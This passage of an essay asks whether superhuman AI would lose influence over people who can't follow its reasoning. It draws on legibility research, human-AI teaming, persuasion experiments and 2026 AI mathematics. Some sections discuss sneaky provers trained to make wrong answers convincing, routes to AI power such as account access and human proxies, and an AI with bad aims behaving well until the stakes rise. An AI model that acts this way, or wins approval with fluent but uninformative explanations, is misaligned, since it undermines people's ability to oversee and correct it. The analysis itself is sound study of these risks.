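Over successive rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, although the second result comes from a pilot that the researchers think may be flawed. The final helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and it solved many more problems, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax." It is a loss of performance, unlike a legibility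 penalty, which is a loss of influence or approval.

Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check, perhaps because such a small verifier couldn't judge them at all. This looks a little like a comprehension range, but a verifier as large as the prover also led to poor legibility, and Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose bad settings for both extremes.

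Later work suggests that this legibility tax is avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original loss in accuracy at 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved instead of 80%. To avoid this loss, it trains one model to solve problems without regard for clarity and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer look convincing.

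The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model that had to be correct and checkable at once got 22.3%. Part of that gap may exist because the single model had no chance to reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee used small, old models. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody has measured whether human readers find them easier to check.

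### Do stronger models lose weaker readers?

Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful this reasoning is to a weaker reader, using small language models as the readers. They took 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, showed the small models the first part of each, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. A weak model should struggle to finish if the strong model's reasoning skips steps.

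More accurate models tended to help the weak models less, with a correlation of −.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness. The communication explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was practically tied for third in accuracy, helped the weak models most. Ranking the twelve models by overall accuracy and helpfulness gives a correlation of only about −.17. With so few models, even −.39 would be compatible with no relation.

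The more consistent contrast was between brief and lengthy reasoning. Some of the most helpful models wrote thousands of words, repeated themselves and often changed course. Small language models are an imperfect substitute for human readers, who would lose patience with such text.

### Partners of unequal skill

A strong partner can also fail by assuming that the weaker one will play equally well. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) examines this in versions of chess in which a strong program and a weaker one play on the same side. Programs built to find nearly perfect moves made poor partners, because a strong position is of little use to a partner that doesn't know how to continue from it. The researchers trained other programs to allow for a weaker partner's mistakes. Teams with these programs beat teams with a leading program based on AlphaZero, even though the new programs were worse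 at ordinary chess.

The weaker partners were also programs, so they could not have felt talked down to or left out. The advantage came entirely from choosing moves that suited the partner. A manager whose plan only another expert could carry out would face the same problem, and the group's results would suffer as well as the manager's ratings.

Studies of people playing with AI have mostly used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other only a limited number of hints, so a good player must guess what a partner means by a hint as well as understand its literal content. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop strategies that a human partner has never seen.

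*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best learned Hanabi programs by then slightly outperformed programs that followed hand-written rules, but people still considered the rule-based ones better teammates. The rule-based programs used hints in ways familiar to human players and relied on explicit models of what a human partner would do. The highest average score any rule-based program had reached with people was 15, while pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website averaged 17.

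This is the closest AI parallel to colleagues who rate a brilliant manager poorly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability, because the two kinds of program also differed in whether their behavior was familiar, and a weak player with unfamiliar behavior might be just as unpopular.

Later studies have tried to separate the influence of an AI partner's skill from that of its familiarity. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had a wide range of Hanabi programs play with one another, measured each one objectively, and selected five to play with people. The five ranged from one that plays at random to one that follows common human conventions, and included a learned program that responds almost entirely to the facts of the game rather than guessing at its partner's intentions. This range allows skill and familiarity to vary separately.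 In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned one. The learned program had trained by playing with the rule-based one, which should have made its habits less alien than those of a program trained only with itself. The study aimed to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, which scores alone can't measure.

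### Ratings of AI managers and advisers

The nearest equivalent to the 2017 study would assign employees AI managers of varying ability and have the employees rate them after several months. No such experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The best available substitute is people's ratings of their partners in the persuasion experiments, where an AI acted more like an adviser or a salesperson than a boss.

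People rated the more capable, full-speed AI about 12 points higher (out of 100) than the slowed-down version for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also rated it about 7 points higher for how well understood they felt and about 6 points higher for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Only the rating for how human the partner seemed was lower, by 7.5 points. If seeming unlike the group were enough to lower people's opinion of a very capable partner, the other ratings should have dropped too.

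People also preferred AI to human professionals. In the last of the 2026 experiments, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years competed with AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants rated the AI more highly on all 14 questions about how it had encouraged them to give, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may have rated everything highly because they had been convinced.

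These experiments don't establish that ratings keep rising with intelligence. The full-speed AI was faster and more talkative than the restricted one, but it was no better at reasoning. People may also feel differently about an adviser they meet for ten minutes than about a manager who assigns their work.

### What made mathematicians accept AI proofs

In 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe results from AI, including some that none of them had managed to prove. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post.

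The conjecture concerns maps, which here are polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Points close to each other then never land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, distant points never do either, and another polynomial formula can reverse the map. The counterexample fits on three lines:

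$$\begin{aligned} F_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone comfortable with fractions can confirm in a few minutes that the three points share this image. Computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement, including one by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. People accepted the result because it was easy to check, before they had any idea why it was true.

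The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. He remarked that the example looked like "a massive miracle," since more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. He then rebuilt it from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same result. This construction explains most of the apparent miracle, but Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step and confirmed it by calculation. He also discussed the problem with an AI chatbot, so AI helped with the explanation as well as the discovery.

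Longer proofs can't be checked by hand so quickly. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A mathematician can therefore accept the theorem without following the argument, provided they trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

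A computer had also verified OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts still examined the proof and accepted it in November. Experts can judge things that a proof checker can't, such as whether the formal statement captures the physical theory. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

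Mathematicians could judge some AI results by their usual standards. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) wrote that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

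A correct proof can go unaccepted because no expert has checked it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) points to dozens of AI-generated submissions on a website devoted to Erdős's problems. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so. The obstacle is partly a shortage of experts' time, and even if an AI explained itself perfectly, experts would still have to find time to read the explanation.

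Early evidence suggests that AI and human mathematicians also reason differently. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. Readers can rely less on what they already know when a proof takes a different route, though it isn't necessarily harder to follow.

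Tao also worries about how AI writes. Its proofs often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the new idea, though he expects this to improve. But he thinks a proof can also be too polished. Human authors slow down, apologize or add an unusually careful lemma where they struggled, which shows readers where the hard part is. Without such signs, a text may be "easy to read and hard to learn from." A few multiple-choice questions straight after reading, as in the Google trial, might not detect that problem.

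## Whether the argument carries over from human leaders to AI

In the persuasion experiments, AI discussed matters that most adults can follow. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns systems whose thinking would be far beyond ours, and many warnings about them assume that very great intelligence would bring very great power. Some skeptics answer that this isn't how power works among people. Set out in full, the argument from human leaders is:

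1. People who are far more intelligent than their followers lose influence over them.
2. The gap in intelligence itself causes the loss.
3. An AI far more intelligent than people would face a larger gap than any human leader does.
4. Therefore, its intelligence would not by itself bring it power.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that an AI can gain power only through people who willingly follow it. The conclusion is modest because an AI could still get power from money, weapons or human allies.

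### Who makes the argument

The closest version of the argument comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen* summarizes his public conversation with his business partner, Ben Horowitz. This is apparently the conversation that a16z's *Beyond Chatbots* presents as the closing keynote of their firm's Runtime conference. TeamDay quotes Andreessen as calling it "a real problem" if a leader's IQ is more than one standard deviation from the followers', in either direction. TeamDay attributes the finding to the US military and adds that an AI with an IQ of 1,000 might be too alien to lead effectively.

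TeamDay cites no study for the claim, and the number doesn't match Simonton's theory, in which the best leader is already 1.2 SDs above the group. Simonton does set a limit of one SD, but on how far an individual follower can be below the leader.

Andreessen attributes the problem to leaders who can't model what their followers are thinking, whereas Simonton's theory attributes it to followers who can't understand the leader. An AI could have one problem without the other. In the same conversation, Andreessen says that language models can now accurately reproduce a focus group of real people. If so, AI already has some of the ability that he thinks overly intelligent leaders lack, and I see no obvious reason why a more capable model would lose it.

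In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion without relying on an inverted U. He observes that "the physicists are not running the world" and thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Developers are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, but he doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power. He doesn't deny that AI could seek power, and he thinks a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

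Adam Elkus emphasizes people's resistance in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the obstacles that plans meet in practice. He says that in stories about an AI takeover, only people encounter friction, even though the AI depends on people to act for it. Real people are harder to manage than the people in these stories. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, and American health authorities failed to get the public to wear masks during the pandemic.

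"Wear a mask" is a very easy message to understand, so these examples suggest that people often refuse or cheat even when they fully understand what someone wants. They don't support the comprehension explanation. Elkus concedes that this doesn't decisively refute the takeover scenarios. But he goes too far when he says that intelligence alone doesn't make us any better at getting what we want from people. In the Essex experiment, more intelligent managers got more out of randomly assigned teams.

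### Why physicists don't run the world

Patel's remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it seems. Andreessen puts the correlation between intelligence and success at 0.4. If that is right and intelligence helps equally at every level, with no peak, the most successful person in a million would be about 4.75 SDs above average in success but, on average, only 0.4 × 4.75 = 1.9 SDs above average in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 129. The rest of their success would come from luck, ambition, charm and connections. The most powerful people would therefore seldom be the most intelligent, even if more intelligence always brought more power.

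TeamDay also overstates Andreessen's figure by saying that IQ explains 40% of outcomes. The figure is a correlation of 0.4, and the share of variance explained is its square, or 16%. Even with a small share, someone extremely far ahead in intelligence could still have a large advantage. A reader of Patel's blog makes a related point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader says that other traits matter too, but that intelligence can still be a strong input.

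Another reader, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI might not have to choose between kinds of ability. Human societies have to combine the talents of different people, because someone who understands physics may be hopeless at politics. An AI trained on the right data could have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work together toward the same goals. This is speculative, but the analogy does have a real weakness here. People rarely have extreme ability in several areas, mainly because extreme ability in any one area is rare, whereas developers can train one model in all of them.

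### Does the gap itself reduce influence?

The best human evidence concerns ratings of leaders' effectiveness, which are only loosely related to power. A manager with disappointing ratings still controls a budget and decides who gets promoted. The decline in ratings at high intelligence is also uncertain, since a plateau could have produced a similar curve in the 2017 data.

It's also unclear whether the gap in intelligence between managers and their raters causes the low ratings. Antonakis and colleagues didn't measure the raters' intelligence, and several other explanations fit the results. If very bright managers get low ratings because they are impatient, an AI that never interrupts and patiently answers repeated questions should avoid the problem. If companies promote brilliant specialists who are bad with people, the low ratings result from promotion policy and have no bearing on AI.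 But if people mark leaders down for seeming unlike the rest of the group, an AI could do worse than any human.

Even if the intelligence gap between leaders and followers is what lowers perceived effectiveness, an AI would face that gap only when leading people. In Simonton's Model 4, the best level of intelligence for a leader rises with the group's average, so an AI leading other AIs might be close to that level. A reader of Patel's blog expects fewer barriers to communication between AIs than between AIs and humans, and thinks the difference will keep growing. In a company staffed mostly by AIs, a manager might be effective even if no human could understand it.

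### Beyond the range of the data

Of the 379 managers in the 2017 study, only 171 had the test scores needed for the main results. The highest IQ among them was 146, and only about 10 had IQs above 130. The test has 50 questions, and a perfect score would have converted to an IQ of only 160. Any conclusion about an AI far more intelligent than people depends on extending the curve well past the highest IQ in the study.

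Two curves that are hard to tell apart among middle managers make very different predictions when extended to a superhuman mind. The parabola fitted to the managers' ratings predicts that a person with an IQ of 200 would be rated about 12 SDs below the peak. That is a drop of about 5 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. Simonton's own curve levels off just above zero.

The IQ scale also can't measure intelligence far above the human range. An IQ expresses how someone ranks among people, and if scores follow a normal distribution, the most intelligent of eight billion people should have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. No comparison with humans could give that number a meaning, so it is only a figure of speech for "much smarter than anyone."

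Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI risk, thinks most people misjudge the scale of intelligence. In an essay on Read the Sequences, he describes a diagram on which he put the "village idiot" right next to Einstein, since a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. If Yudkowsky is correct, research on human leaders covers only a tiny part of the scale, and a drop in perceived effectiveness within that part is little evidence of what happens beyond it. The research also wouldn't support the expectation that influence keeps rising with intelligence.

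Readers of The Argument, an online magazine, have debated the same problem. One writes that someone with an IQ of 130 might not plan better than someone with an IQ of 120, but almost certainly plans better than someone with an IQ of 80. On this view, intelligence outweighs other factors only when the gap is large. Another reader replies that the mathematician Terence Tao is much smarter than almost everyone else, yet his relation to other adults is nothing like a parent's to a toddler.

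Parents are far more intelligent than their toddlers and control them even though the toddlers can't follow their reasons. However, parents are also bigger and stronger, own the house and have legal authority over them. The comparison therefore shows that someone can have power without being understood, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone would be enough.

### What the formula implies for an AI

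Simonton's theory at least makes it possible to calculate what an AI would need to avoid the penalty. If people can follow a speaker who is up to w SDs above them, influence peaks at this distance above the group's average:

$$z = \frac{w}{2} + \frac{\ln 2}{w}$$

With a range of six SDs, the peak is 6/2 + 0.693/6 = 3.12 SDs above average, compared with 1.19 for a range of one SD and 1.73 for a range of three.

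The table converts these into IQs on Simonton's 16-point scale and adds the net influence of a leader at two much higher levels.

| Comprehension range (w) | Peak IQ | Net influence at the peak | Net influence at IQ 148 (z = 3) | Net influence at IQ 196 (z = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 0.19 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

With a range of six SDs, an AI at an IQ of 148 would lose practically nothing. At 196 it would be well past its peak but would still have more than twice the influence that any leader can have with a range of one SD.

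A wide range doesn't protect an AI forever, though. Once a leader is above nearly everyone in the group, hardly any critics remain, and net influence is simply the share of people within range:

$$I \approx 1 - \Phi(z - w)$$

The share of the group that can follow the AI therefore depends on the difference between the AI's distance above the average person (z) and the range (w). If the two are equal, half the group can follow it. If the range is two SDs wider than the distance, 98% can. If the range stays at six SDs while the AI is ten SDs above average, only about one person in 30,000 can. The penalty shrinks as w increases only if the AI's ability to explain keeps up with the difficulty of its ideas.

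Simonton assumed that people's language grows more complex along with their problem-solving ability. The two may go together in humans because the same education and reading produce both. Developers can train an AI's style separately from its ability to solve problems, and one model can rewrite another's work, so an AI's speech need not become more complex as it gets smarter. Some ideas may still have no plain version.

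### Ways around the penalty

An AI can fit its words to each listener, which human leaders can rarely do. A chief executive addressing the whole company has to choose one level of difficulty, and risks boring some people and confusing others. An AI can talk with every employee separately, using diagrams for one and a spreadsheet for another. Simonton's reasons for not simplifying mostly don't apply in private conversations, because the experts don't hear the version meant for beginners.

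People may also accept advice they can't understand if its source has a good record. If half of the people who can't understand a leader defer to them anyway, the decline in Simonton's model nearly disappears. An AI far more intelligent than everyone would depend almost entirely on this kind of trust for its influence. A weather model earns trust quickly because its forecasts can be checked within days, but there will be much less evidence for judging a model that recommends a thirty-year energy policy.

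Machines can check some work, as they did with the proofs that mathematicians accepted in 2026. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, this is a powerful way around the gap. It helps much less with a question like whether to close a school, where nobody can define a correct answer exactly in advance.

An AI could also work through human spokespeople. If an AI advises a popular minister, voters only need to follow the minister. The minister still has to understand the AI, or at least trust it, but one person is easier to convince than an electorate. If people can follow only someone up to one SD above them, passing an idea down from six SDs above average would take a chain of about six people, and almost nobody is intelligent enough to fill the top places. Less capable AIs could fill them, although part of the idea may get lost at each step.

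An AI might gain influence without anyone's approval. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because banks respond to the right passwords and signature, whatever anyone thinks of the billionaire's reasoning. An AI with access to accounts and computer systems would have some of this power, and so would an automated firm that sold better products at lower prices. Its customers wouldn't need to understand its strategy, just as they don't need to understand a supermarket's supply chain.

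The same essay also gives reasons to doubt that intelligence makes it easy to break into this system. Its author suspects that a large enough advantage could allow a sudden jump in power, for example through new technology, but isn't sure that any individual has ever made one. Intelligence alone may also become less useful for acquiring resources as people put more of the world's resources behind accounts, permits and property rights.

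### What might keep the penalty in place

Some ideas may be hard to simplify however good the explainer is, because a summary of a plan that depends on hundreds of interacting facts has to leave most of them out. In the formula, human memory and attention may put a limit on w that no increase in the AI's intelligence would raise.

People may also distrust what they can't check, and this can be reasonable. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests that voters often don't want a scheming leader who pursues goals as effectively as possible, because it's easier to verify that someone with plain virtues will serve their interests. This differs from the comprehension explanation, since voters might understand everything a clever candidate says and still worry about what the candidate isn't telling them. An AI would face the same suspicion with fewer ways to ease it, because it has no family,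 local reputation or years of shared work for people to judge it by.

An AI also isn't a member of the group, and Antonakis and colleagues argue that leaders should be representative of the people they lead. An AI that schedules a hospital ward's night shifts hasn't worked them, as the nurse who runs the ward has, however clearly it explains the schedule. In the persuasion experiments, people thought more highly of a full-speed AI than of a slower one, even though the full-speed one seemed less human, but they weren't choosing someone to represent them.

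Institutions may insist on explanations even if individuals don't. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, and a judge who can't explain a ruling risks an appeal. Such rules could keep an AI out of a role even if it is otherwise the best candidate. They could also encourage its makers to supply an explanation that sounds right, whether or not it describes how the AI reached its decision.

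Elkus adds that people will have AIs of their own, so an AI trying to manipulate a company would face staff with access to other AIs, some nearly as capable. In Simonton's model, a leader who is more intelligent than everyone else no longer has critics, but these other AIs would fill that role. A rival AI can point out a flaw that no human present would have noticed and tailor the criticism to each listener.

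### Being understood and seeming to be understood

In the formula, w stands for how far people can follow a speaker, which could mean that they understand a proposal or only that they feel they do. People who understand it can apply it to a new case, predict what would make it fail and notice when a step is wrong. The feeling alone can come from short sentences and familiar examples. It may be enough to win people's support, but they need to understand the proposal to judge whether it deserves that support.

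People could feel they understand an AI even when it is far too intelligent for them to check its reasoning. Suppose they can check the reasoning only if the AI is within one SD of their own level, but clear and confident prose makes them feel they understand an AI up to six SDs from their own level. An AI three SDs above the group's average would then have a net influence of 0.996, although only about 2% of the group could tell whether it was right.

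Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans to a company board, and 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| What the board gets | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation nobody can follow | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A fluent explanation that doesn't help the board judge | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| An explanation that helps the board judge | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Both clearer explanations greatly reduce the legibility penalty. But the fluent one gets more approval than the informative one, because the board can't see what is wrong with the bad plans. A developer that trained its AI to maximize approval would therefore choose the fluent version, which leads the company to carry out three times as many bad plans.

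In experiments, people who debated politics with AI could barely tell whether its claims were false, and readers of simplified texts became more confident but still got more than half the questions wrong. Those readers did learn something, so simplification can both improve understanding and inflate confidence.

It is therefore unclear whether the absence of this penalty for AI would be good. Withholding support from an AI whose reasoning they can't follow gives people some protection if it is mistaken or has bad aims, but they also lose any good advice they turn down. A hospital that refused every treatment its doctors couldn't explain from first principles would harm its patients, and patients already consent to operations they understand only in outline.

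Patients can reasonably rely on surgeons whose reasoning they can't follow because surgeons have licenses, colleagues who review their work and legal liability for negligence. Similar arrangements could justify relying on an AI that nobody fully understands. A good record would also help, but it provides the least evidence about rare decisions with irreversible results, and an AI with bad aims could behave well until the stakes were high enough.

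A direct test would be to give people plain explanations of plans, some sound and some with a serious flaw deliberately added. If people approve both kinds equally often, the explanations are persuading them without helping them judge the plans. Criticism from a rival AI might help them find the flaws, but they would then have to choose between two fluent explanations, and the more persuasive one would not always be right.
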